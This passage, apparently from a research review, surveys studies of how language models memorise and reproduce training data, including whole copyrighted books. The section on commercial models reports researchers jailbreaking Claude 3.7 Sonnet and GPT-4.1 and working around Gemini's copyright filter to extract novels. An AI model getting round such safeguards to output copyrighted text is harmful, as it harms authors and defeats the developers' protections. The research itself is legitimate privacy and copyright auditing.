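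The difference between tasks also depends on how long training lasts. After one pass over the data, the rates for summarisation (14.12%) and dialogue (1.60%) were almost the same as before fine-tuning. The summarisation rate then rose mostly between the third and fifth passes, while the dialogue rate built up over ten. The decoding rule also affects the difference, since random sampling cut the summarisation model's rate from 22.33% to 5.82% but left the sentiment model's at about 0.9%.

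Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models, each on a single task. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards. Within that size range, larger models memorised more when fine-tuned for summarisation or dialogue, but not for sentiment analysis or question answering.

Later tests support the ranking of the tasks more than the size of the rates. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same categories of match. In one of its comparisons, the total for summarisation was about 0.6% after ordinary training and 0.4% after federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The total for classification was 0.000% both times. The fine-tuning method also matters. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) used a similar plagiarism measure and reports near-zero rates in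 GPT-2 and Llama 3 models fine-tuned by training only a small adapter. The task alone doesn't determine the rate, since Borkar and colleagues found a 300-fold difference between web pages and emails on the same task.

### Code models

For code, the extraction rate depends heavily on the type of snippet tested. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), licences made up only 0.7% of the test snippets, but every model memorised them far more often than any other type. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that StarCoder2-3B reproduced 75.61% of the "data carriers" (snippets that mainly hold data) in its test set. After fine-tuning on other code, the figure dropped to 18.90%, and licences became even harder to extract. Fine-tuning also led to memorisation of the new data. The fine-tuned 15-billion-parameter version reproduced 68.66% of the licences in a test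 set drawn from that data.

These tests don't show whether a model that solves a programming problem is recalling a solution. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall in eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. They changed each problem by increasing amounts while preserving its meaning, by paraphrasing written instructions or renaming variables in code. They expected performance to drop abruptly after small changes if a model was recalling solutions, and to decline gradually if it was using general skill. Their sensitivity score is the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps.

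| Task | Typical sensitivity | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Describing code in words | Below 0.3 | |
| Writing code | 0.2–0.4 | StarCoder on APPS, about 0.8 |
| Writing tests | 0.4–0.7 | |
| Repairing programs | 0.5–0.8 | Defects4J, 0.2–0.4 |
| Finding security flaws | 0.4–0.8 | CVEFixes, below 0.1 |

This is weak evidence that models memorise more for some tasks than for others. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can also mean the model never learned the skill properly. They measured performance differently for each task and paraphrased instructions for code writing but renamed variables for the other tasks, so a difference between two rows may come from the method. They also didn't know most of the models' training data, so they couldn't compare problems that were in it with problems that weren't.

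StarCoder offers a partial check because its developers are known to have trained it on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. Its high score on APPS fits the theory, but its score on CodeContest did not stand out in the same way.

The low scores on Defects4J and CVEFixes, which researchers have long suspected of leaking into training data, don't rule out memorisation either. A model that fails the original problem has little performance to lose when the problem is changed. Djiré and colleagues also suggest that a model might still solve a slightly changed problem if its training data contained very many copies of the original.

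### Languages other than English

Most extraction studies use English text or code. *Shared Path* covers 95 languages, using 50,000 passages per language where enough text was available. It compares mGPT models, which generate text from left to right, with mT5 models, which fill in missing text.

Across all the languages, the amount of training text was a poor guide to memorisation. The study then compares only languages that the model represents similarly. It measures this from the model's internal representations of the same sentences in each language. For every pair of similar languages i and j, it multiplies the difference in memorisation m by the difference in training tokens t, then adds up and rescales the results:

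ρ = Σ(mᵢ − mⱼ)(tᵢ − tⱼ) / √[Σ(mᵢ − mⱼ)² × Σ(tᵢ − tⱼ)²]

Like an ordinary correlation, ρ lies between −1 and 1. A negative value means that when two languages are similar, the model tends to memorise more of the one with less training text.

| Model | Exact matches, all languages | Exact matches, similar languages | Probability, similar languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT-101 | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
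| mGPT 1.3B | 0.22 | −0.49 | −0.63 |
| mGPT 13B | 0.18 | −0.13 | −0.78 |
| mT5-small | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.53 |
| mT5-base | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| mT5-large | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The last column uses the probability of the true continuation instead of exact matches. The pattern holds in all three mGPT models, although it is weak for exact matches in the largest. In mT5 the pattern is mostly absent or reversed, so it may depend on the architecture.

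It is also uncertain how much of this is memorisation. The mGPT continuations were only 15 tokens long and were not compared with unseen text. Exact-match rates across all the models ranged from 0.02% to 1.56%. In Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison, OLMo 2 32B had a false-positive floor of 1.84% with 10-token continuations. The floor is probably lower for these weaker models and slightly longer continuations, but predictable text could still explain many of the matches. Fifteen tokens can also cover less text in a language with little training data, because tokenisers often split text in such languages into smaller pieces. Shorter passages are easier to complete, which could produce the same pattern without any extra memorisation.

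In the mGPT models, languages that scored high for memorisation with one prompt length also scored high with the others (correlations above 0.9). Scores were also correlated across model sizes, with a lowest correlation of 0.71. A tester could therefore use a small model to choose which languages to examine in a larger one from the same family.

An English-only audit would miss passages that a model has memorised in other languages. Scaling the English rate wouldn't correct for this, because the auditor wouldn't know whether that rate was too high or too low for any particular language. English is among the languages with the most training text in these models, and the mGPT results suggest that a related language with less text may have a higher rate. However, many languages with little text had lower rates than the well-resourced ones.

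### Models that fill in masked text

A diffusion language model can generate text in orders other than left to right. It starts with a sequence in which some or all tokens are masked. It predicts every masked token, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats with those tokens now visible until no masks remain. It can use text on both sides of a gap and fill several tokens in one step. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) describes such models as "any-order" versions of ordinary language models.

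Diffusion models can memorise text too. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes small diffusion models trained on Wikipedia text that first learned general patterns and later in training began to copy their training text.

The standard extraction test doesn't fit diffusion language models because it assumes a visible prefix, a hidden suffix and a fixed order of generation. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, therefore allow the hidden tokens to be anywhere in the text. They count a text as extractable under a given mask if the model has a probability of at least p of restoring every hidden token exactly within n tries.

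The chance of success on one try depends on the route, meaning which tokens the model fills at each step. For a single route, it is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens, each calculated from what was visible when that step began. Because routes vary at random, Luo and colleagues average over R of them:

P ≈ (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_R) / R

The number of steps a model takes to fill in hidden tokens also affects recovery. Suppose two tokens are hidden and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, but the probability of the second rises to 0.9 once the first is in place. The chance of recovering both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the model fills them at once, and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if it fills them one after the other. Luo and colleagues prove that splitting steps in this way never lowers the chance of exact recovery, provided the order stays the same and extra correct context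 never makes a correct token less likely. In their experiments, recovery became more likely with more steps, though they tested only masks that the model could already fill correctly in a single step more than 1% of the time.

To compare diffusion with ordinary generation, they then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same data, with the same tokeniser and settings, and fine-tuned both for one pass on the Enron emails. Each model had to complete 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers from the 100 tokens before them. The table shows how many a tester would have at least an even chance of recovering within 10,000 tries. It also includes LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model fine-tuned on the same emails.

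| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 1.1B, all tokens in one step | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B, one token per step | 16 | 0 |
| Left to right, 1.1B | 213 | 5 |
| LLaDA-8B, all tokens in one step | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B, one token per step | 179 | 23 |

Under matched training, the left-to-right model yielded 13 times as many email addresses as the diffusion model did at the setting where it revealed the most. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, and its prompts suit left-to-right generation. Luo and colleagues suggest that random masking makes it harder for the diffusion model to learn long unbroken passages. The gap might narrow if the prompts included the text on both sides of each address.

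The LLaDA results show that a low extraction rate isn't a fixed property of diffusion models. LLaDA-8B came close to the smaller left-to-right model on email addresses and exceeded it on phone numbers. It is larger and had trained on about 150 times as much text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training data. An operator might run such a model in few steps for speed, and an audit of the product would then find little memorised data. Anyone who downloaded the parameters could fill in one token at a time and recover far more.

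### Adding documents to the prompt

Many products search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Earlier work suggested that this reduces leakage of training data because the model can rely on the documents instead. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on individual passages.

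One study drew 50,000 random passages from the Common Crawl part of the Pile and tested three open-weight, instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B). It computed the probability each model assigned to a passage's 32-token continuation after a prefix of 32, 64 or 128 tokens. It repeated this with the most relevant document from a collection of 67,655 placed before the prefix and, separately, with the least relevant one. A passage counted as exposed if its continuation had a probability above e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. At that threshold, a tester would need about six million tries for an even chance of seeing the continuation.

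The table shows the effect of adding the relevant document. The last two columns follow from the published totals and overlaps.

| Model and prefix length | Exposed with prefix alone | Exposed with document | No longer exposed | Newly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 28 | 7 |
| Llama 3, 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 24 | 37 |
| OLMo 2, 32 tokens | 87 | 74 | 22 | 9 |
| OLMo 2, 128 tokens | 582 | 592 | 22 | 32 |
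| Falcon, 32 tokens | 44 | 44 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon, 128 tokens | 571 | 567 | 16 | 12 |

Most exposed passages stayed exposed whatever came before the prefix. With 32-token prefixes, putting the relevant document first reduced the number of exposed passages for Llama and OLMo. For Falcon the number stayed at 44, but seven passages dropped out and seven others replaced them, so comparing totals alone would miss the document's effect.

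Adding a document to Llama's 32-token prompts cut the number of exposed passages by 18%, but seven passages that had been below the threshold rose above it. If one of those contained somebody's address, that person would be at greater risk even though fewer passages were exposed overall. A test without documents would have missed all seven.

The added document had less effect on which passages were exposed when prefixes were longer. Of the passages Llama exposed with or without the relevant document, 72% were exposed in both cases with 32-token prefixes and 91% with 128-token prefixes. At 128 tokens, the relevant document exposed more passages than it suppressed in both Llama and OLMo, so Satvaty and colleagues' conclusion that context suppresses exposure more often than it enables it doesn't hold in every setting.

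Irrelevant documents also changed which passages were exposed, so the model's use of useful information isn't the only cause. But relevance had some effect of its own with short prefixes. Among the Llama passages exposed in at least one condition with 32-token prefixes, 70% had a lower probability after the relevant document than after the irrelevant one.

Most of the changes were in passages already close to the threshold, but individual shifts could be very large. Given the opening lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama would have needed about a billion tries for an even chance of producing the next lines exactly. With a retrieved document that included a discussion of words for someone who loves silence, it would have needed about 4,600. For one piece of directory boilerplate, the probability fell from about 6% to practically zero.

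Some of the exposed passages may not be memorised. The Pile isn't the published training corpus of these models, so Satvaty and colleagues rely on all three having trained on text from Common Crawl. They also had no unseen text for comparison, and their threshold is low. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues needed a threshold about 80 times higher, on longer continuations, to keep false positives to 0.1%. In one published example of a newly exposed passage, the continuation repeats sentences from the prefix, so the model could have copied them from the prompt. The finding that context changes the probability of particular continuations holds whether or not the passages were in the training data, but the number of memorised passages depends on whether they were.

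Chat formatting had a larger effect than any document. It inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn between the prefix and the continuation, which sharply lowered the measured rates in all three models. The training text had no marker at that point, so the test no longer measures whether the model can continue the sequence it learned. A low rate in chat format is relevant to ordinary use of a chat product, but it doesn't show that the model has forgotten the text.

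### How far correct answers depend on training text

A model can also draw on its training data without reproducing a passage, for example when it answers a factual question in two words. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied this in the Pythia models, which trained on the Pile. They paired phrases from each question with related phrases from its correct answer, and searched the Pile for documents that contained both. For each pair they calculated:

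number of times both phrases occur in the same document / number of times the question phrase occurs

They then measured the correlation between this ratio and the probability the model assigned to the answer phrase. They call this correlation "distributional memorisation", which is a looser idea than memorising a specific passage.

The results differed by task:

- **Trivia questions.** The correlation was above 0.35 for the best-fitting phrase length, and dependence on training text increased with model size.
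- **MMLU exam questions.** Questions that mainly needed knowledge showed a correlation above 0.25, and those that needed reasoning generally showed less. In both groups the correlation fell as models grew, although their scores improved.
- **Translation.** There was no significant correlation. Larger models produced more phrase pairs that appeared in no training document.
- **School mathematics.** There was again no significant correlation, but the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

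A separate analysis, which estimated how much individual training documents had influenced the models' answers, gave the same order, with trivia first, then MMLU, then translation. Wang and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for two of the tasks to resemble the training text either more or less closely. Pythia 12B answered 28.7% of trivia questions correctly with the more familiar instructions and 23.2% with the less familiar ones. Its mathematics scores were 2.7% and 2.8%, too close to show any effect.

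The trivia result is the most convincing because all three kinds of evidence agree. The mathematics result provides very little evidence about what successful reasoning depends on, because the model failed almost every problem. A search for matching phrases would also probably miss cases where a model reuses the structure of a solution it has seen but changes the names and numbers.

More training text on a subject can improve both recall and general skill, so better performance on common subjects doesn't show which one a model is using. Wang and colleagues found that translation scores rose with the number of matching phrase pairs in the Pile, even though the models' probabilities didn't follow the frequencies of those pairs. They think the models learned a general skill from the extra text and transferred it between languages.

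Two tests of knowledge gave opposite trends with model size, so a result on trivia can't be assumed to hold for exam questions, let alone mathematics. A model may also have memorised many training sequences even if its performance on a task depends little on phrase frequencies. The Pythia models' translations showed no significant dependence on these frequencies, yet Biderman and colleagues found about 2.4 million memorised training sequences in the same model family.

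## Recovering books and other text from open and commercial models

Most extraction rates are averages over many documents, so an author can't use even an accurate rate to find out whether a model has memorised a particular novel.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, drew random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages. This average does not show how memorisation is distributed across books. If all the books were the same length, a model could reach it by memorising 1,200 books completely and nothing of the others, or by memorising 0.6% of every book. The sample is also too small to assess any single book, because even 10,000 random passages would have about a 95% chance of including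 none from a given book.

### Measuring one book at a time

To measure individual books, Cooper and colleagues ran the probabilistic extraction test along the full length of each one:

1. Take 100 tokens from the start of the book and split them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
2. Compute the probability that the model generates the suffix exactly, given the prefix, under top-k sampling with k = 40.
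3. Move 10 characters forward and repeat, until the end of the book.
4. Mark every character that lies in at least one suffix whose probability reaches a threshold τ.

The share of marked characters is the book's coverage:

coverage(τ) = characters in at least one suffix with probability ≥ τ / all characters in the book

*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so this procedure tests about 27,000 overlapping passages. Coverage counts each character only once, even if it falls in more than one passing suffix. For example, if the suffixes at characters 201–400 and 301–500 of a 1,000-character text both pass, they cover 300 characters, or 30% of the text.

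The main threshold is a probability of 0.1%, which requires the model to assign each suffix token a probability of about 87% on average. Random sampling would take about a thousand tries to produce a passage at that threshold, but a systematic search for the most probable continuations can often produce a nearly identical version on the first attempt.

The passages overlap heavily because outsiders don't know where the developer split the book for training. Xu and colleagues had found that recall can drop sharply when a prompt starts in a different place from the training window, so a test with few starting points could miss memorised text. The overlap also makes coverage a generous measure. Each character lies in roughly 20 suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them passes, so a book could in principle reach full coverage even if 19 out of 20 passages failed. Coverage therefore can't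 be compared with an extraction rate for random passages.

The 0.1% threshold is strict. Cooper and colleagues ran the procedure on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. In one, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed. The highest probability among the other roughly 62,000 passages was around 10⁻¹⁶, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Coverage at 0.1% therefore leaves out much memorised text that would be hard to extract, as the later matched comparison on *The Da Vinci Code* confirmed.

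### Two hundred books in fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues applied this procedure to 200 books from Books3 and 14 open-weight base models. The models included several versions of Llama and Pythia, which were trained on Books3, and DeepSeek V1 67B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B, whose developers have not disclosed whether they used it. Microsoft's Phi 4 served as a control because its training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The researchers picked 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 for variety, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

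Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% in both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, but many had more than 10%. The table compares J. K. Rowling's *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* at three probability thresholds.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
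| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on both books, so training on a book isn't enough for a model to memorise it. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* rises to 96.3%.

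The same model had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the right prefixes, it would produce the suffixes covering more than half of the text with a probability of at least 25% each, so a user would see each one after about four tries. The model had not memorised the editor's foreword or the appendix that the Books3 copy also contains, so that file alone probably doesn't explain why it memorised the novel. More likely, the training data contained the text of *1984* many times.

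*Memorization* (2025) found that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity, measured by its number of ratings. But in the Hubble experiments, which controlled the number of copies of each book in the training data, popular books were barely easier to memorise than obscure ones. Popularity may therefore matter mainly because popular books appear more often in ordinary training data.

Similar-sized models from different developers memorised very different amounts of the same book. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B. The book was chosen at random, so heavy memorisation wasn't confined to titles the researchers had picked because they expected it. The Qwen and DeepSeek figures might be low because those models' training data contained fewer copies of the book, or none. But coverage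 of *Harry Potter* also varied between model families, even though the results strongly suggest that all the developers had the complete book.

Larger models generally had higher coverage than smaller ones. *Sandman Slim* was an exception at the 50% threshold, where coverage was 0.26% for Pythia 12B and 0.12% for Llama 3.1 70B. Such small amounts could come from little more than a copyright page, so this is weak evidence against the trend.

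At similar sizes, Llama 3 models had typically memorised more of a given book than Llama 2 models, and Llama 2 models more than Llama 1. These differences are harder to explain, because Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly ten times as much text as Llama 1, and the Hubble experiments had found that a larger corpus weakens memorisation of a text when the number of copies stays the same. A developer who relied on this dilution effect alone would have expected Llama 3 to memorise less. The number of copies may well have grown between versions, or Meta may have trained on its books more times, but it hasn't published enough about the training data for outsiders to check.

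Nearly all the large models completed some of the same passages. The seven largest all completed the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous lines that many websites quote. Phi 4 completed four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including verses from the King James Bible and a quotation from a speech by Barack Obama. A model may be able to complete famous passages like these without having trained on the books they appear in.

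The low scores also depend on the prompt, and short prefixes can badly underestimate how much of a book a model can reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes but nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. However, a long stretch of *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the threshold at every prefix length tested.

A defensible claim about whether language models memorise books therefore has to name the model, the book, the prompt length and the threshold. In most of this study's combinations of model and book, the model had not memorised the book, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984*. Naming only the model isn't enough, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of one novel and almost nothing of another, and *The Alchemist* shows that naming only the book isn't enough either. On a website that accompanies the study, *How much do open-weight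 LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) stress that their claims depend entirely on the measurement procedure, and provide results for each of the 200 books.

The share of memorised books in this sample can't be generalised to the rest of Books3, because the researchers deliberately chose half of the titles. The 100 randomly chosen books would support a rough estimate for Books3, but not for books outside it.

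### From passages to a whole novel

High coverage doesn't mean that a model can write out a book from beginning to end, because every passage in the test starts from 50 tokens of the real text. A mistake in one passage therefore has no effect on the next. A model that continues from its own output can go wrong once and never return to the original.

Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model the first six tokens of the opening chapter, and it then continued from its own output. They used beam search rather than sampling. Beam search follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Their program also supplied chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter.

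Researchers tried a handful of settings before the model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. A word-by-word comparison gave a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 means identical. Most differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics, although the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search involves no randomness, so the same settings produce the same text every time.

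This was possible because the model gave the true text very high probabilities throughout the book. Cooper and colleagues describe the result as an extreme case, unrepresentative of most of the other books they tested. The *Harry Potter* result shows that a model can contain a recoverable copy of a full-length novel, but it can't be used to estimate how many other novels are recoverable.

### ChatGPT under two different tests

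Anyone can compute the probability that an open-weight model will produce a given passage, but a customer of a commercial product can usually only send prompts and read the replies. The standard extraction test also works poorly on chat models, because they are trained to answer messages and often don't continue a passage even when they have memorised it.

Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model that seems private under one attack can reveal much more training text under another. When they tested the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 with an attack that had worked on other models, it seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model. A different kind of prompt, which disrupted its chat behaviour, made it produce training text at 150 times its usual rate. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of at least 50 tokens, the longest slightly over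 4,000 characters. OpenAI hadn't published the training data, so they counted only passages with exact matches in a large collection of web text, which left out any training text missing from that collection.

The model had memorised these passages before either test. The first test showed only that one way of prompting rarely extracted them, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that ChatGPT had memorised little. A negative result generalises to another procedure only if there is some reason to think that procedure wouldn't extract more.

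The factor of 150 doesn't carry over to other chat models either, because it compares two procedures on one version of one product. Multiplying another model's low extraction rate by 150 can't be expected to give its true rate.

### Four commercial models in 2025

Ahmed and colleagues looked for much longer texts. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models, giving the models only a short opening passage of each book. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States and two were in the public domain.

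They measured success by near-verbatim recall:

recall = words in matching stretches of at least 100 words / all words in the book

A stretch can contain small gaps where the output differs from the book, but the words in those gaps don't count. Stretches that appear out of order may not count either. This rule is far stricter than the five-word minimum at issue in the fine-tuning dispute, and it probably misses some extracted text.

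The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest stretch (words) | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get past safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 on GPT-4.1 before they recovered any text. The costs in the table don't include those attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start, and the researchers' summary describes both as "not jailbroken". However, they still had to adjust their approach to Gemini to keep Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text from ending the runs.

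GPT-4.1 cost the least only because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The 4.0% of the book extracted from it amounts to about 3,200 words, at roughly 43 cents per thousand. A thousand words cost about $1.60 from Claude, 15 cents from Grok and 4 cents from Gemini. Even at the lowest price, extraction is a poor way to obtain a novel, because the output has gaps and errors that a reader without the original might not notice, and pirated copies are easier to find.

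### Why the four figures are not a ranking

Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model to recover the most text, and mainly reported the most successful run. For Gemini, they chose the settings by testing them on the *Harry Potter* book itself. Recall on that book varied widely across nine combinations of two settings, and the best combination wasn't always the best for other books. Gemini's 76.8% is therefore the top result of a search, and its typical result would be lower. They also tried only one simple way of getting past safeguards, and only on two of the models. A different attack might have changed the models' ranking.

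Results for other books varied as much as in the open-weight study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of four books: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the four models passed the opening test for Courtney Milan's romance *The Duchess War*.

The percentages also depend on the length of the book. Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3%, but the novel is so long that this came to about 3,700 words, more than GPT-4.1's 4.0% of *Harry Potter*. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote new scenes with the book's characters and events, which may matter for other purposes but isn't extraction.

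As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and every model failed the opening test. This control is limited because they never ran the main part of the procedure on an unseen book. But no model could produce thousands of words of a novel in the right order by chance, so the long matches are evidence of memorisation even without the control.

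Two of the books that Claude reproduced almost completely, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, are also books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost completely. The researchers mostly chose books because Llama had memorised them, so this overlap was almost inevitable and doesn't show that an open model can reveal what a closed one has memorised. To find out how well Llama's results predict Claude's, they would also have to test a good number of books that Llama had barely memorised.

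The companies have since replaced all four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disappeared from Anthropic's chat interface by the end of November 2025, though the procedure still worked on some of the systems on 9 December. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026. The Decoder mentions RECAP, a related method from Carnegie Mellon University, but the team tested it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3. The fine-tuning experiments by Liu and colleagues used models of similar age. The 2025 figures therefore can't be quoted as rates for current products, which may have memorised more or less text and may have better safeguards.

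### What the weights hold and what a product lets out

A product can output much less memorised text than its model's weights contain. In the main experiment, for example, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of each book it had begun to reproduce. Ahmed and colleagues then recovered more text by starting again at every chapter and retrying after refusals. The model sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one.

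The second experiment took more effort and used the first sentence of every chapter, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 4.0%. But those sentences don't contain the rest of each chapter, so GPT-4.1 must have memorised the additional text. The 4.0% mostly reflected when the product stopped returning the book's text.

Some safeguards change the model's weights. Training a model to chat and to refuse certain requests, for example, makes it less likely to recite memorised text but does not necessarily erase that text from the weights.

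The figures of 96.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same *Harry Potter* book measure different things, so neither can substitute for the other. The Llama figure is the share of the book in passages that the model would generate at least once in a thousand tries, given 50 tokens of the book's text each time. The Claude figure is the share of the book that appeared in the output of one long run, after the model was given a short opening.

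Outsiders usually can't see a closed model's probabilities, so extraction gives them only a lower bound on how much text the model has memorised. To find out how much of that text a product will output, testers have to use the product itself, with its filters running, and record the date and version.

Findings about downloadable weights stay valid much longer than findings about products. Cooper and colleagues note that people downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025. Meta can't remove the memorised text of *1984* from those copies, even if it changes its own products.

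## How often training text appears in ordinary use

The book experiments measured capability. Propensity is how often a model reproduces training text when nobody is trying to make it do so. It has no single value for a model because it depends on what people ask. For example, a model might reproduce no training text in a thousand conversations about holidays, then print a licence notice in its first conversation about software.

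### Everyday requests to chat models

Aerni and colleagues tested 11 chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google on 3,696 prompts of the kind an ordinary user might type. The prompts covered 15 tasks in creative writing (such as short stories and satire), explanation (such as tutorials and encyclopedia articles) and argument (such as film reviews and recommendation letters).

The companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022 instead. They counted a character as reproduced if it lay in a run of at least 50 characters that also appears in that collection, after discounting words that the prompt had supplied:

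overlap rate = characters in such runs / all characters in the answer

Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, while the usual 50-token minimum is 150 to 200 characters. Some matches were distinctive phrases found on only a few web pages, but many were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". The overlap rate therefore includes common phrases as well as memorised text.

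The average share of output that overlapped with training text ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. It also varied widely between tasks. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%, while half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit forum had no overlap.

In a rough matched comparison using news articles, the overlap rate was almost twice as high for events before a model's training cutoff as for later ones, though each group had only 20 prompts. This suggests that memorisation accounts for a good part of the overlap. Ordinary news phrasing could explain much of the rest, but a model writing about a new event can also reuse memorised sentences from older articles.

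Aerni and colleagues applied the same rule to stories, explanations and film reviews that people posted online after the models' cutoffs. The median human text had no overlap in any of the three groups, while the models' medians were as high as 7.5%. The human average for film reviews was over 7%, largely because of plagiarism. Of 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied other websites.

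Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of the models' answers contained a matching run of 100 characters, so a smaller share would meet the 50-token standard. About 0.01% contained a matching run of 1,000 characters. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of existing code in a tutorial on setting up a web server.

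The researchers found similar overlap rates in 72,839 real conversations from two public collections, though with older models and only in English answers of at least 500 characters. The result is therefore not limited to the prompts they had designed. Instructions from a product's operator can reduce the overlap. Telling the Llama models to write entirely original text lowered their average overlap from about 16% to 6%, but even with that instruction, models occasionally reproduced runs of 600 to 700 characters.

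### Open models checked against all their training data

Barmina and colleagues chose three models whose developers had published all the training data, so they could search it for matches. Comma is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text, from a collection called Dynaword, and one-third Common Pile. OLMo 3 32B, the largest of the three, was trained on a corpus called Dolma 3.

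They tested each model in five settings, with 10,000 outputs per setting for each corpus. The model received no prompt in one setting and a single common word in another. Two settings used natural sentences that don't occur in the training data, with everyday sentences in one and sentences from sources similar to that data in the other. The fifth setting prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of a training document. The table shows the share of outputs that contained a training passage of at least 50 tokens.

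| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence similar to the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Opening of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Barmina and colleagues also measured near-verbatim recall, the share of an output's words that lie in near-verbatim matches with a training document. This share was 4 to 57 times higher with prefixes than with natural sentences.

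Recall was at least as high without a prompt as with prefixes in three of the four model-corpus pairs, although only OLMo 3's increase was clearly larger than sampling error. Recall was lower for DFM Decoder on Common Pile because the model mostly wrote Danish without a prompt.

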